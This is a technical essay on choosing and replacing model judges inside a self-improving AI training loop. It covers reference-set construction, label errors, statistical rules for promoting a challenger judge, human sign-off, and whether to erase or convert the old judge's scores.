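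Iacob and colleagues drew 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and split them into three parts with similar mixes of grades. They don't mention keeping all proofs of a problem in the same part. With only 30 problems in the collection, the sample averages ten proofs per problem. If the split is otherwise random, the chance that a problem with ten proofs is missing from a given part is about $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2%. Most problems probably appear in all three parts, so the audit mainly measures skill at grading new proofs of familiar problems.

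Test results suggest that models that write proofs can score much higher on familiar problems than on new ones. Luong and colleagues found that Grok 4 Heavy earned 76.2% of the marks on problems from a 2025 American olympiad but 11.1% on newly written problems. They suspect overfitting. The new problems may also have been harder, but their own best model scored 69.0% on the olympiad problems and 61.1% on the new ones, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain Grok's gap.

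A reference set is also less informative than its size suggests when its items share sources. In one RQGM experiment, a grader agreed with the experts on 67.3% of 548 proofs, but these came from only 20 problems. If the proofs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 63% to 71%. Iacob and colleagues resampled whole problems instead and got an interval of 57.6% to 76.9%, about as wide as 90 independent proofs would give.

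The same applies to code, where the natural source is the repository. Two tasks from one project may share conventions and unusual interfaces, so a reviewer who learns them on one task can do better on the other.

### How the DeepSWE set was built

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 repositories and no official split, so Iacob and colleagues made one. They first ranked the tasks by difficulty, using 6,679 recorded attempts by three models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) at five levels of reasoning effort. They compared failure rates at the highest level, breaking ties with each lower level in turn. This separated 106 of the 113 tasks, whereas the highest level alone would have separated only 25.

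They then assigned whole repositories to the three parts. They generated 400 assignments, improved them by swapping groups of equal size, and kept the one whose parts were most alike in failure rates and programming languages. That assignment had 28 tasks for edits, 57 for promotion and 28 for the audit. Promotion got the most because its tasks guide the search.

Each task supplies two patches (code changes) from the recorded attempts, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The 57 promotion tasks therefore give 114 rows. For the failed patch, Iacob and colleagues chose the attempt that came closest to passing at the highest effort level that had a failure. These failed patches pass 91% of the tests on average. The reviewer never sees the tests or the reference solution.

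The pairing removes several shortcuts. A reviewer that goes only by the task, the repository or the programming language must give both patches the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right. Iacob and colleagues say that because models wrote both patches, the two differ only in correctness. That may be slightly too strong, since the patches can come from different models and a reviewer might do a little better by recognising the stronger model's style.

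Near misses make the test demanding, because the reviewer has to find a specific fault in mostly working code. They also increase the risk of wrong labels. Suppose nine of a task's ten failed attempts contain real faults, and the tenth is correct but fails a badly written test. The correct patch probably passes more tests than the others, so the selection rule picks it as the rejected example. A person should check the rejected patches that fail only one or two tests.

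### What wrong labels do to the comparison

Suppose a share $e$ of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random. A judge with true accuracy $a$ matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 88% scores 80.4%, and one with a true accuracy of 84% scores 77.2%. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3.2.

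| Wrong labels | Judge of 88% measures | Judge of 84% measures | Gap in points | Perfect judge measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 4.0 | 100% |
| 5% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 3.6 | 95% |
| 10% | 80.4% | 77.2% | 3.2 | 90% |
| 15% | 76.6% | 73.8% | 2.8 | 85% |
| 25% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 2.0 | 75% |

If label errors are random, the better judge still scores higher on average, but developers need more items to detect the difference. If the errors follow a pattern, the worse judge can score higher. Suppose ten labels out of a hundred are wrong, all on fluent but unsound papers that a committee accepted. A judge that is right on 88% of the papers, including all ten of these, agrees with 78% of the labels. A judge that is right on 84% but wrong on all ten agrees with 94%, so developers promote the worse judge because it makes the same errors as the committee.

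### How often people and programs get labels wrong

Zhao and colleagues note that at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, two committees independently reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each committee made random errors at the same rate $e$, they would disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of the papers, so $e$ would be about 15%.

The problem is worse in a balanced set, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, because acceptances are less certain than rejections. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers and disagree on a quarter, the second would reject half of the papers the first accepts but accept only a sixth of those it rejects. The second committee would therefore match only about 67% of the labels in a balanced set.

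Even a reviewer that knew each paper's exact chance of acceptance, $p$, could not do much better. With these figures, $p$ averages 1/4 and has a standard deviation of 1/4, and the best possible accuracy on a balanced set is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{4}{3}\,\mathbb{E}\big|p - \tfrac{1}{4}\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{4}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 83\%$$

Yet the best reviewer in the RQGM experiments matched 88% of the decisions. With only 100 papers, luck could account for the difference, and the real acceptance rates may not have been a quarter. The reviewer may also have used clues other than quality, such as the conference template or decisions in its underlying model's training data. Developers could check for memorization by testing the reviewer on papers from a conference held after the model's training ended.

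A shared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) reviews the evidence from education. In one experiment, 28 graders of introductory programming work shared a rubric and still had near-zero reliability, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In British clinical examinations, the examiner's strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

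Using several graders per item can help. If three graders each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the 4-point gap shrinks only to about 3.8 points. A majority vote doesn't remove an error that all three share, so developers should also record disagreements and have the graders discuss them.

Grading programs can reject correct answers because they fail to find them in the output. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran a data-analysis agent on 153 tasks with numerical answers. A human check found 72 of its answers correct and 81 wrong. A strict grader that took the last number in the agent's output recognised only 26% of the correct answers. The same grader recognised 86% with a better method of finding the answer in the text, and a language model that read the full output recognised 97%. None of the three accepted any wrong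 answers.

All the errors therefore went in one direction. In a reference set, labels like these would lower the scores of judges that accept good work and so favour judges that are too strict. Zheng and Hsu also found that follow-up prompts asking for a single number raised the share of tasks with a gradable answer from 36% to 97%. Their human labels came from one person, who could see the automatic grades during the initial check, so the 97% may be slightly too high.

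### Adding and correcting labels

A reference set needs revision when people find wrong labels, when the agent starts producing work unlike anything in the set, or when the leading judges all score too highly on the set for it to distinguish them. It also needs revision if developers change their minds about what good work is. New items should come from entirely new sources. Developers can move an item from the audit set to the promotion set, but never back, because by then the loop has used it to choose judges.

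Corrections can introduce bias. If people recheck only the items that a favoured challenger got wrong, every correction raises that challenger's score. It is fairer to recheck every item on which any candidate disagreed with the label, along with a random sample of the rest. The people rechecking shouldn't know which judge gave which verdict.

After any revision to the reference set, developers need to rescore both judges on the new version. Suppose the incumbent matched 84 of 100 labels, and people then correct six of them. The incumbent matched only one of those six before the correction and matches five afterward, so its score rises to 88. A challenger scores 86 on the new version. If developers compare that with the incumbent's old score of 84, they promote the worse judge.

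Changing $k$ of $N$ labels can move one judge's score by up to $k/N$ and the gap between two judges by up to $2k/N$. Six corrections in a set of 100 could therefore shift the gap by up to 12 points, three times the 4-point lead in the earlier example.

The RQGM's guarantee of improvement also depends on fixed labels. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the loop compares judges exactly on a fixed set of $N$ equally weighted items, each replacement gets at least one more item right than the judge before it, so there can be at most $N$ replacements. Once the labels change, this count starts again, and scores from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable.

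Rescoring after a label is corrected takes little compute if the training loop has stored each judge's verdicts, because it only has to compare them with the new labels. Both judges have to run on any new items. Developers should revise the reference set only at a handoff, before comparing the judges, and record the version of the set beside every score.

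## Deciding whether a challenger replaces the incumbent

At a handoff, the training loop has a record of how many reference examples each judge got right and wrong. These records often differ in length. The incumbent may have graded all 100 examples and a recent challenger only eight. The loop has to decide whether the challenger's record justifies a switch, which means losing every score that depended on the old judge.

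### The RQGM's rule

For a judge with $S$ right answers and $F$ wrong ones, Iacob and colleagues compute the best-belief score

$$BB = \text{5\% quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

The calculation starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then updates on the judge's results. The judge's score is the accuracy it then has a 95% chance of exceeding. Among judges with at least five results, the RQGM promotes the one with the highest score, and it keeps the incumbent on a tie.

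The scores below, like the other worked figures in this section, are arithmetic and not results from a run.

| Record | Raw accuracy | Best-belief score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.73 |
| 65 of 100 | 65% | 0.57 |
| 84 of 100 | 84% | 0.77 |
| 88 of 100 | 88% | 0.81 |

When all the judges have graded the same number of examples, the penalty for short records doesn't affect the ranking. One more right answer always raises the quantile, so 85 of 100 beats 84 of 100, as it would on raw accuracy.

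### The two guarantees

Let $Q(e)$ be the accuracy of judge $e$ on the full reference set. If the loop has the exact value of $Q(e)$ for every candidate, each new judge is more accurate than the one it replaces, because the incumbent is one of the candidates and wins ties. Iacob and colleagues point out that this still holds if the loop compares only a shortlist that includes the incumbent.

The second guarantee covers estimates. If every candidate's estimated score is within $\eta$ of its exact score, then the judge with the highest estimate satisfies

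$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge \max_e Q(e) - 2\eta \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

The factor of two arises because the winner's estimate may be too high by $\eta$ while the best judge's is too low by $\eta$. Suppose $\eta$ is 3 points. An incumbent with an exact score of 85% could be estimated at 82%, and a challenger with an exact score of 79.1% could be estimated at 82.1%. The challenger would win, and the reference score would fall by 5.9 points.

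With best-belief scores, $\eta$ can be large because the scores are deliberately low. A judge that is right on 88 of the 100 reference examples has an exact score of 0.88 and a best-belief score of 0.81. An $\eta$ large enough to cover that gap allows a loss of about 13 points. Iacob and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks towards zero as records grow, so the guarantee is informative only for long records.

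Losses could also add up over several handoffs, with up to $2\eta$ lost in each. Keeping every former incumbent in the comparison prevents this, because the winner is then always within $2\eta$ of the best of them.

On DeepSWE, the RQGM made 11 replacements with only 8 distinct reviewers, so some reviewers returned after being replaced. That would be impossible with exact scores on a fixed criterion, because each new reviewer has to score higher than the one it replaces. Either the estimates were noisy or the criterion changed. The criterion could have changed because that run also gave reviewers credit for rejecting an adversarial pool, which the loop rebuilds after each replacement.

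### Whether the challenger is really better

The rule that Iacob and colleagues use compares the lower bound for one judge with the lower bound for another, but never tests the difference between the judges. They therefore overstate what the rule does when they say in their July 2026 post that a challenger wins only when they are "fairly sure it is statistically better".

Suppose the challenger is right on 88 of 100 examples and the incumbent on 84, and that they differ on 16 examples, with the challenger right on 10 and the incumbent on 6. On the other 84, both are right or both are wrong, so those examples don't show which judge is better.

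A paired test looks only at the 16. If the judges were equally accurate, each of these examples would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would be

$$p = 2 \times P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(16, \tfrac12) \ge 10\big) = 2 \times \frac{14{,}893}{65{,}536} \approx 0.45$$

Two equally good judges would therefore produce a gap this large nearly half the time. The challenger may well be better, but the result is weak evidence that it is.

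The number of examples needed to detect such a gap depends on $d$, the true difference in accuracy, and $D$, the share of examples on which exactly one judge is right:

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting a gap between equal judges. With $d = 0.04$ and $D = 0.16$, the formula requires about 780 examples, nearly eight times as many as the RQGM used to choose its paper reviewers. Detecting a gap of 8 points would take about 190 examples.

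Having both judges grade the same papers reduces the number of labels needed, because two similar judges tend to make the same mistakes, which cancel out of the comparison. If each judge graded different papers, detecting the 4-point gap would take about 1,180 papers per judge.

### Short records and many challengers

The five-result minimum lets a challenger replace the incumbent on very little evidence. A challenger that is right on 5 of 5 scores 0.61, which beats any incumbent that is right on 68 or fewer of 100. An incumbent that is right on 65 of 100, for example, scores 0.57.

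A judge with a true accuracy of 60% gets five out of five about 8% of the time. Among ten such challengers, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6^5)^{10} \approx 55\%$$

If enough challengers compete, one can succeed by guessing. If fifty judges toss a coin for each verdict, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will get five out of five. In the RQGM, every variant has its own reviewer, and the archive can hold about 220 variants by the handoff at evaluation 8,192.

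Some features of the system reduce this risk. The search tends to return to variants with good records, so a lucky judge will often get more tests before the handoff. Strong incumbents are also hard to beat by luck. To overtake a judge that is right on 88 of 100 tests, a challenger with a perfect record needs at least 14 tests, and a judge that is right 60% of the time would get its first 14 all right less than once in a thousand attempts.

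A later handoff can also undo a mistake. If the lucky judge's record reaches 30 out of 50, its score drops to about 0.48 and the old incumbent can replace it. But if the gap between handoffs doubles each time, the wait for the next one may be as long as the run so far.

An experiment by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, shows how often decisions based on small samples go wrong. A program chose among seven settings for a numerical integration method. In each of 40 rounds, the simplest policy compared the current setting with a nearby one on eight sampled tasks and adopted the new one if it looked better. At one error tolerance, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs included at least one switch that was harmful or made no difference.

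Having many challengers remains a problem even with longer records. Suppose ten challengers are exactly as good as the incumbent and all eleven judges grade the same 100 examples. Each is equally likely to come first, so the incumbent is kept only about one time in eleven, or slightly more often because it wins ties. The loop would replace it nearly nine times in ten, erasing scores each time for no gain.

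### The case for a light rule

The RQGM's rule requires almost no extra work, because the search has already collected the results. It also avoids a weakness of strict tests, which reject most challengers that are better than the incumbent. The table shows how often each of three rules would promote a single challenger when both judges grade the same 100 examples and differ on about 16 of them.

| Challenger's true accuracy | Any lead wins | Lead of at least 5 examples | Paired test at the 5% level |
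|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points higher | 81% | 45% | about 20% |
| Equal | 45% | 13% | under 5% |
| 4 points lower | 13% | 2% | under 1% |

(The paired test here is one-sided: it asks only whether the challenger is better.)

A strict test makes sense when a wrong switch does far more harm than a missed improvement. In a training loop, the harms can be similar. Switching to a challenger that is 4 points worse means the agent trains under a slightly worse judge for an epoch. The agent also ends up with a worse judge than it could have had if a challenger that is 4 points better is rejected. The main extra drawback of switching is that it erases scores, which justifies some preference for the incumbent, but perhaps not one as strong as a test at the 5% level creates.

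This argument is strongest early in a run, when epochs are short and there are few scores to lose. It is weaker at the last handoff, because the winner may guide a third or more of the run. The argument also assumes one challenger with a full record, and the light rule does much worse with many challengers or short records.

### Stricter requirements

The strictest standard for a replacement is proof that it is better. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes an idealized program that can change even its own goal, but only if it can prove that the new goal is better according to the old one. A judge shouldn't approve its own successor, because a lenient judge might approve another lenient judge. A scheme with handoffs therefore has to use the reference set, not the incumbent, as the old standard.

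Developers can make the comparison stricter without requiring a proof, most simply by giving every serious candidate the same examples. The loop can use the best-belief score to pick five challengers, then run those five and the incumbent on all 100 examples. The first guarantee then applies to the shortlist. This takes at most 600 evaluations, and fewer if the loop has stored earlier verdicts. Running 220 challengers on 100 examples each would take 22,000 evaluations, more than the RQGM's whole budget of 12,288.

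With equal records, developers can require a minimum lead. Requiring a lead of five examples cuts the chance of promoting an equally good challenger from 45% to 13%, as the table shows. The required lead should be larger when a switch would create more work, such as when the loop would have many scores to regrade.

A stronger requirement is a paired test with a limit on errors over the whole run. Wu and colleagues first let the system choose a candidate by any method it likes. They then freeze the candidate and the incumbent, and compare them on new evidence. If the run may make a wrong promotion with probability at most $\delta$, attempt number $k$ gets an error allowance of

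$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These allowances never add up to more than $\delta$, however many attempts there are. With $\delta = 5\%$, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. If the judges differ on 16 examples, the challenger has to be right on at least 13 of them at the first attempt, 14 at the second and 15 at the tenth. Failed attempts count too, and several challengers at the same handoff count as several attempts unless a single test covers them all.

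Adding examples after a failed test and trying again would break the limit. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second test that developers can check at any time. In its simplest form, it works like a series of bets:

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is 1 if only the challenger is right on example $i$, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The stake $\lambda$ is a fraction fixed in advance. If the challenger is no better, the chance that $E_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, ten wins and six losses give

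$$1.25^{10} \times 0.75^{6} \approx 1.7$$

The threshold for a 5% error rate is 20. If the challenger kept winning at the same rate, $E_n$ would reach 20 after roughly 600 examples.

Wu and colleagues have tried their full procedure in a real training loop only briefly, with two attempts on an image-recognition task, one accepted and one rejected. To work as promised, the procedure also needs valid new evidence for every attempt, and a fixed set of 100 examples can't provide that for long.

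### Good work, bad work and important subgroups

A judge can have a good total score while handling only one kind of example well. In a balanced set, about 3% of random groups of five contain only good work, and a judge that accepts everything would be right on all five. Developers should therefore require a minimum number of results on good examples and on bad ones, and score the two separately. RQGM's rule already separates them in runs with an adversarial pool, but combines them into one record when there is no pool.

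Separate scores matter most when the set is unbalanced, for instance after developers add samples of the agent's recent work. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by the average of their accuracy on each class. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule:

| | Violations caught | Harmless responses cleared | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
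|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 76% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 57% | 92% | 90% | 75% |

Judge B has the higher plain accuracy, but judge A gives the stronger signal when the violation rate changes. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random, so this advantage may be larger or smaller for real judges.

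Similarly, a challenger can improve overall while getting worse on a subgroup that matters. Suppose 20 of the 100 reference papers are theoretical. A challenger could judge 13 of them correctly, down from the incumbent's 17, but judge 75 of the other 80 correctly, up from 67. Its total would rise from 84 to 88, but that gain would matter little if training then led the writer to produce weak theoretical papers that the challenger accepts.

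But a rule against any loss in any subgroup would block most good challengers. Suppose a challenger is truly 4 points better in every subgroup, and the reference set has five subgroups of 20 papers each. With the disagreement rate used above, the challenger would still show a loss in at least one subgroup a little less than three quarters of the time. It is more practical to name one or two critical subgroups in advance, collect extra examples for them, and allow a small measured loss.

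### Human sign-off

People can also check things that the totals don't show, since promotions are rare enough to make this practical. The most useful examples to read are those on which the two judges disagree, and there are only 16 of these in the worked case. A person may find that some labels are wrong or that the challenger is right for a bad reason.

The challenger's instructions are also worth reading. In the Polyglot run, the last promoted reviewer's instructions included the line "Do not invent blockers from missing project context". This may reduce false alarms, but a maintainer might worry that the reviewer would pass a change that breaks code elsewhere in the project. The person signing off should not see how the challenger would change the agent's scores, since a stricter judge can make recent progress look worse.

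### A minimum standard for the winner

A sound comparison identifies the best judge available, but that judge may still not be good enough. Developers could set a minimum standard using two recent tests of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with one human annotator at a time. For each example, they check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the other annotators. The model gets a small allowance because human labels cost more, and it passes if it then does significantly better than at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting.

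That test needs the same people to label every example, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of examples with three human labels each, replaces one label per example with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. Agreement is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. By default, disagreement (1 minus agreement) may rise by a tenth, so if people agree at 0.60, agreement may fall to 0.56. The model passes if at least 95% of the samples stay within this limit.

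In simulations with 100 examples, the test passed 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. On the Loneliness dataset, agreement among people was 0.90, and putting in any of the 11 models cut it to 0.61 or less.

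Most of these datasets have no known right answers, so passing means preserving human agreement. On an image dataset with known labels, eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. When people barely agree, a model that chooses at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A model that follows the majority can also pass while ignoring a minority view. If that matters, developers can run the test separately for each group of annotators.

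Both tests allow a small loss because replacing people with a model saves money. Replacing one model judge with another usually saves much less, so the same allowance would be a poor rule for handoffs. If each new judge could be 2 points worse than the last, ten handoffs could lose 20 points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on updating medical prediction models, where researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. The floor should therefore stay fixed throughout the run, and a challenger should also have to beat the incumbent.

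### Correcting scores instead of replacing the judge

If the incumbent's main fault is that it is too lenient or too strict, developers may be able to correct its scores. Suppose a judge accepts a share $t$ of good work and rejects a share $s$ of bad work. If it accepts a share $a$ of an agent's outputs, an estimate of the share that is really good is

$$\hat q = \frac{a + s - 1}{t + s - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to model judges. In one of their examples, the judge has $t = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$. If this judge accepts 60% of an agent's work, the corrected figure is 50%. The correction needs labelled examples to estimate $t$ and $s$. With these values and an acceptance rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels to get a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide, even if the judge can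 grade unlimited outputs.

The correction helps with reporting how good an agent is, but it won't improve the search within an epoch. If $t$ and $s$ are the same for every agent, the formula rescales all their scores in the same way, so it doesn't change their order or separate agents that the judge couldn't distinguish.

The error rates may also differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured $t + s - 1$ separately for answers from two models. This figure is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Using one correction for both models can then reverse their ranking, and in Fiedler's tests this happened with high apparent confidence.

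Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of outputs changes, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. Fiedler's results show that this condition can fail badly, which is a reason to measure each finalist on recent work from at least two agents before a handoff. A challenger that does well on one agent's work but hardly better than chance on another's could distort the search, even if its overall accuracy is higher than the incumbent's.

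### A short decision procedure

1. Before looking at any results, set the minimum standard, the required lead and the critical subgroups.
2. Use best-belief scores to choose about five challengers. Add the incumbent and any strong former incumbents.
3. Run all of them on the same full reference set, and score good and bad examples separately.
4. Remove any challenger that falls below the minimum standard or clearly loses ground on a critical subgroup.
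5. Take the challenger with the highest balanced accuracy. If its lead over the incumbent is smaller than the required margin, keep the incumbent.
6. If the next epoch is long or a switch would be expensive, compare the two judges again on new examples with a paired test. For a short early epoch, skip this step.
7. Have a person read the examples on which the two judges disagree and the challenger's instructions, then approve or reject the promotion.

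## Making the switch: what happens to the old scores

When a challenger replaces the current judge, the loop still holds hundreds or thousands of the old judge's scores. Keeping them would avoid the work of rescoring, but the search would then rank agents by a mixture of two standards.

Suppose agent A passes 70% of the time under the old judge and 40% under the new one, while agent B passes 65% and 50%. The search tested A mostly before the handoff and B mostly after it.

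| | Old judge | New judge | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 56 of 80 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
| Agent B | 13 of 20 (65%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 53 of 100 (53%) |

A leads by 11 points, although the new judge passes B's work more often than A's. The lead comes from the timing of the tests, and A could keep it even if B had the higher pass rate under both judges. If B had passed 75% of its tests under the old judge, its pooled rate would be 55%, still nine points behind A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

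Further testing corrects the error slowly. If both agents get the same number of extra tests from the new judge, B needs 110 to catch up. Until then the search will probably favour A and build more variants on it. In the RQGM the error also spreads. The search chooses parents by pooling each variant's results with those of all its descendants, so an outdated score raises the pooled result of every ancestor of the variant that earned it.

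### Selective erasure, step by step

Iacob and colleagues avoid the mixture through selective erasure. The procedure begins long before the handoff, with the way the loop stores its results.

1. The loop stores each result with the variant, the role, the task and the outcome. It also lists the judge slots that affected the result and what was in force in each slot at the time.
2. At the handoff, the loop freezes the new judge before collecting any results from it.
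3. The loop deletes every result that depended on the replaced judge.
4. Results that didn't depend on that judge stay, and so do the agents' outputs.
5. The loop recomputes everything it had derived from the deleted results, including the success counts for each variant and branch.
6. When the search next returns to an old variant, the new judge grades that variant's stored outputs.

In symbols, after a replacement in slot $m$ the loop keeps result $z$ only if

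$$m \notin \operatorname{dep}(z) \quad\text{or}\quad \kappa_m(z) = \kappa_m^{\text{new}}$$

Here $\operatorname{dep}(z)$ is the set of slots that affected the result $z$, and $\kappa_m(z)$ is the judge in slot $m$ when the loop recorded $z$, together with any pool of examples tied to that slot.

A result can depend on a judge that didn't grade it. A reviewer's credit for rejecting a paper from the adversarial pool, for example, depends on the earlier reviewer whose acceptance put the paper there. The next replacement changes the pool, so this result has to go too. For a workspace that also contains a coder, replacing the paper reviewer has these effects:

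| Item | Depends on the paper reviewer? | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen reviewer accepts a writer's paper | Yes | Deleted |
| A variant's reviewer rejects a paper from the adversarial pool | Yes, through the pool | Deleted |
| A variant's reviewer matches the known decision on a real paper | No | Kept |
| A program passes executable tests | No | Kept |
| The code reviewer accepts a code change | No, it has its own slot | Kept |
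| The text of a paper | It is an output, not a score | Kept, but counts for nothing until the new reviewer grades it |

Step 5 must also recompute the counters the scheduler uses to choose what to test next. The scheduler favours the least-tested role, so it would pass over a writer whose counter still showed forty tests after its forty scores had been removed.

Erasing the old judge's scores does not remove its influence on the agents. If that judge rewarded a confident tone, the archive will be full of agents that write in one, and their code will still produce it. The new judge can give those agents lower scores, but it can only choose among the variants that the search has produced.

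### What happened without erasure

Iacob and colleagues measured how replacing the judge affects the search by comparing the ranking of variants before each handoff with the ranking afterwards, as new results came in. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is unchanged and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. In the coding, paper and proof runs that erased the old scores, the correlation settled well below 1 and never recovered. In a control run that kept them, it stayed at 0.90 or higher.

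Part of this difference is arithmetic, since the new judge can hardly change the position of a variant with 200 old scores and 20 new ones. If the order changes after the old scores are erased, the new order isn't necessarily better. New scores are few at first, so some variants will move by luck, and even a full regrade by the same judge wouldn't reproduce the old order exactly. A better control would erase the scores and keep the same judge, but no run in the paper-writing ablation table does this.

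In the paper run, every variant in the old top eight changed rank, but results on real papers carried over and preserved part of the old order. The branch that led to the best writer also survived. Its survival is weaker evidence than it may seem, because erasing scores never deletes a variant and the winning branch was identified only in hindsight.

The no-erasure run also stopped replacing its judge. Iacob and colleagues report that outdated scores accumulated and the search kept returning to the same variants. This repetition probably gave newer reviewers fewer chances to build a record on the reference set, which reduced the number of challengers.

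Even so, the two runs ended with judges of similar measured quality:

| Run | Judge's accuracy on the reference set | Writer's acceptance rate under its own judge |
|---|---|---|
| With erasure | 95.0% ± 10.3 | 90.1% ± 3.5 |
| Without erasure | 92.9% ± 10.8 | 90.0% ± 10.7 |

The intervals are wide enough to allow for a difference of several points in either direction. The acceptance rates can't show whether there is one, because each came from a different reviewer. In their July 2026 post, Iacob and colleagues say that erasure turned out to matter most. The evidence supports this for steering the search, but it doesn't show that erasure produces better judges or papers.

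### Converting the old scores instead

Deleting the old judge's scores discards information, because two competent judges usually agree on many outputs. Examination boards also have to compare old and new scores when they change a test, and they often do this by giving both versions to some of the same candidates. Developers could similarly have both judges grade the same sample of outputs, then use the results to convert the old scores to the new judge's scale.

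For accept-or-reject verdicts, the simplest conversion uses two figures from the common sample. Let $u$ be the share of outputs accepted by the old judge that the new one also accepts, and $v$ the share of the old judge's rejections that the new one accepts. An agent's old acceptance rate $a_{\text{old}}$ then becomes

$$\hat a_{\text{new}} = u\,a_{\text{old}} + v\,(1 - a_{\text{old}})$$

If $u$ is 0.6 and $v$ is 0.1, agent A's 70% becomes 45% and agent B's 65% becomes 42.5%. But A's actual rate under the new judge is 40% and B's is 50%, so the conversion wrongly puts A ahead. No values of $u$ and $v$ would get both rates right, because that would require $u - v = -2$, and $u$ and $v$ both lie between 0 and 1. The relationship between the old and new judges' scores must therefore differ between the two agents, so one formula can't be right for both.

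Even here, the converted figure for A may well be more accurate at first than a rate based on fresh verdicts. The converted figure is 5 points too high, whereas a rate based on 20 fresh verdicts has a standard error of 11 points. But the error in the fresh rate shrinks with more tests, while converting more old scores with the same formula doesn't reduce the bias.

Iacob and colleagues reject rescaling the old scores because it would still mix evidence from two standards. A converted score only estimates what the new judge would have given, and its error may depend on the agent, so the paper's guarantees within an epoch would no longer apply.

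Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how well conversion works when a newer version of a model replaces an older one. They had pairs of versions from three model families (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) grade machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three ways in which a judge can change:

- The judge becomes stricter or more lenient but ranks the work as before. Conversion works in this case.
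- The judge gives different weight to qualities such as soundness and novelty, so some pairs of proposals trade places. Two proposals with the same old score may now deserve different scores, and no formula that uses only the old score can separate them.
- The judge stops telling proposals apart. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of them the same score, so there is no useful scale to convert to.

Real replacements combined these changes. The newer Qwen model was mostly more lenient. The best formula, fitted on 40 proposals, cut the average error in predicting its scores only from 0.833 to 0.811 points. The newer Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. For that pair, every formula did worse than using the old scores unchanged, with errors of at least 1.195 points compared with 1.011 for the unchanged scores.

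Zhang and Yang also had the same version grade the proposals twice, a check that the RQGM comparison lacks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. For most versions, agreement between the two sets of grades was between 0.68 and 0.82, but for the older Mistral model it was only 0.34. Agreement between the old and new versions was lower than either version's agreement with itself, at 0.61 for Qwen, 0.51 for Gemma and 0.18 for Mistral. After a replacement, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, 12 to 35 percentage points more than repeated grading by one version would explain.

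They propose a test of about 200 judge calls to decide what to do. Developers shouldn't use the new judge if it gives more than half of the items the same score or barely separates sound items from flawed ones. If the two versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself, developers should regrade the old work. They should convert the scores only if the ranking holds and the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions. On the full set of proposals, none of the three pairs would qualify for conversion alone, since in each the ranking changed by more than repeated grading explains. (Zhang and Yang set these thresholds by convention, after they had seen most of their data.)

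A small sample can also understate the change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two disagreed on 12.5% of pass-or-fail decisions in the 48 test items but on 33% in the larger set. Conversion reduced the larger figure to 19% but couldn't change which proposals ranked highest, because it preserved the old order.

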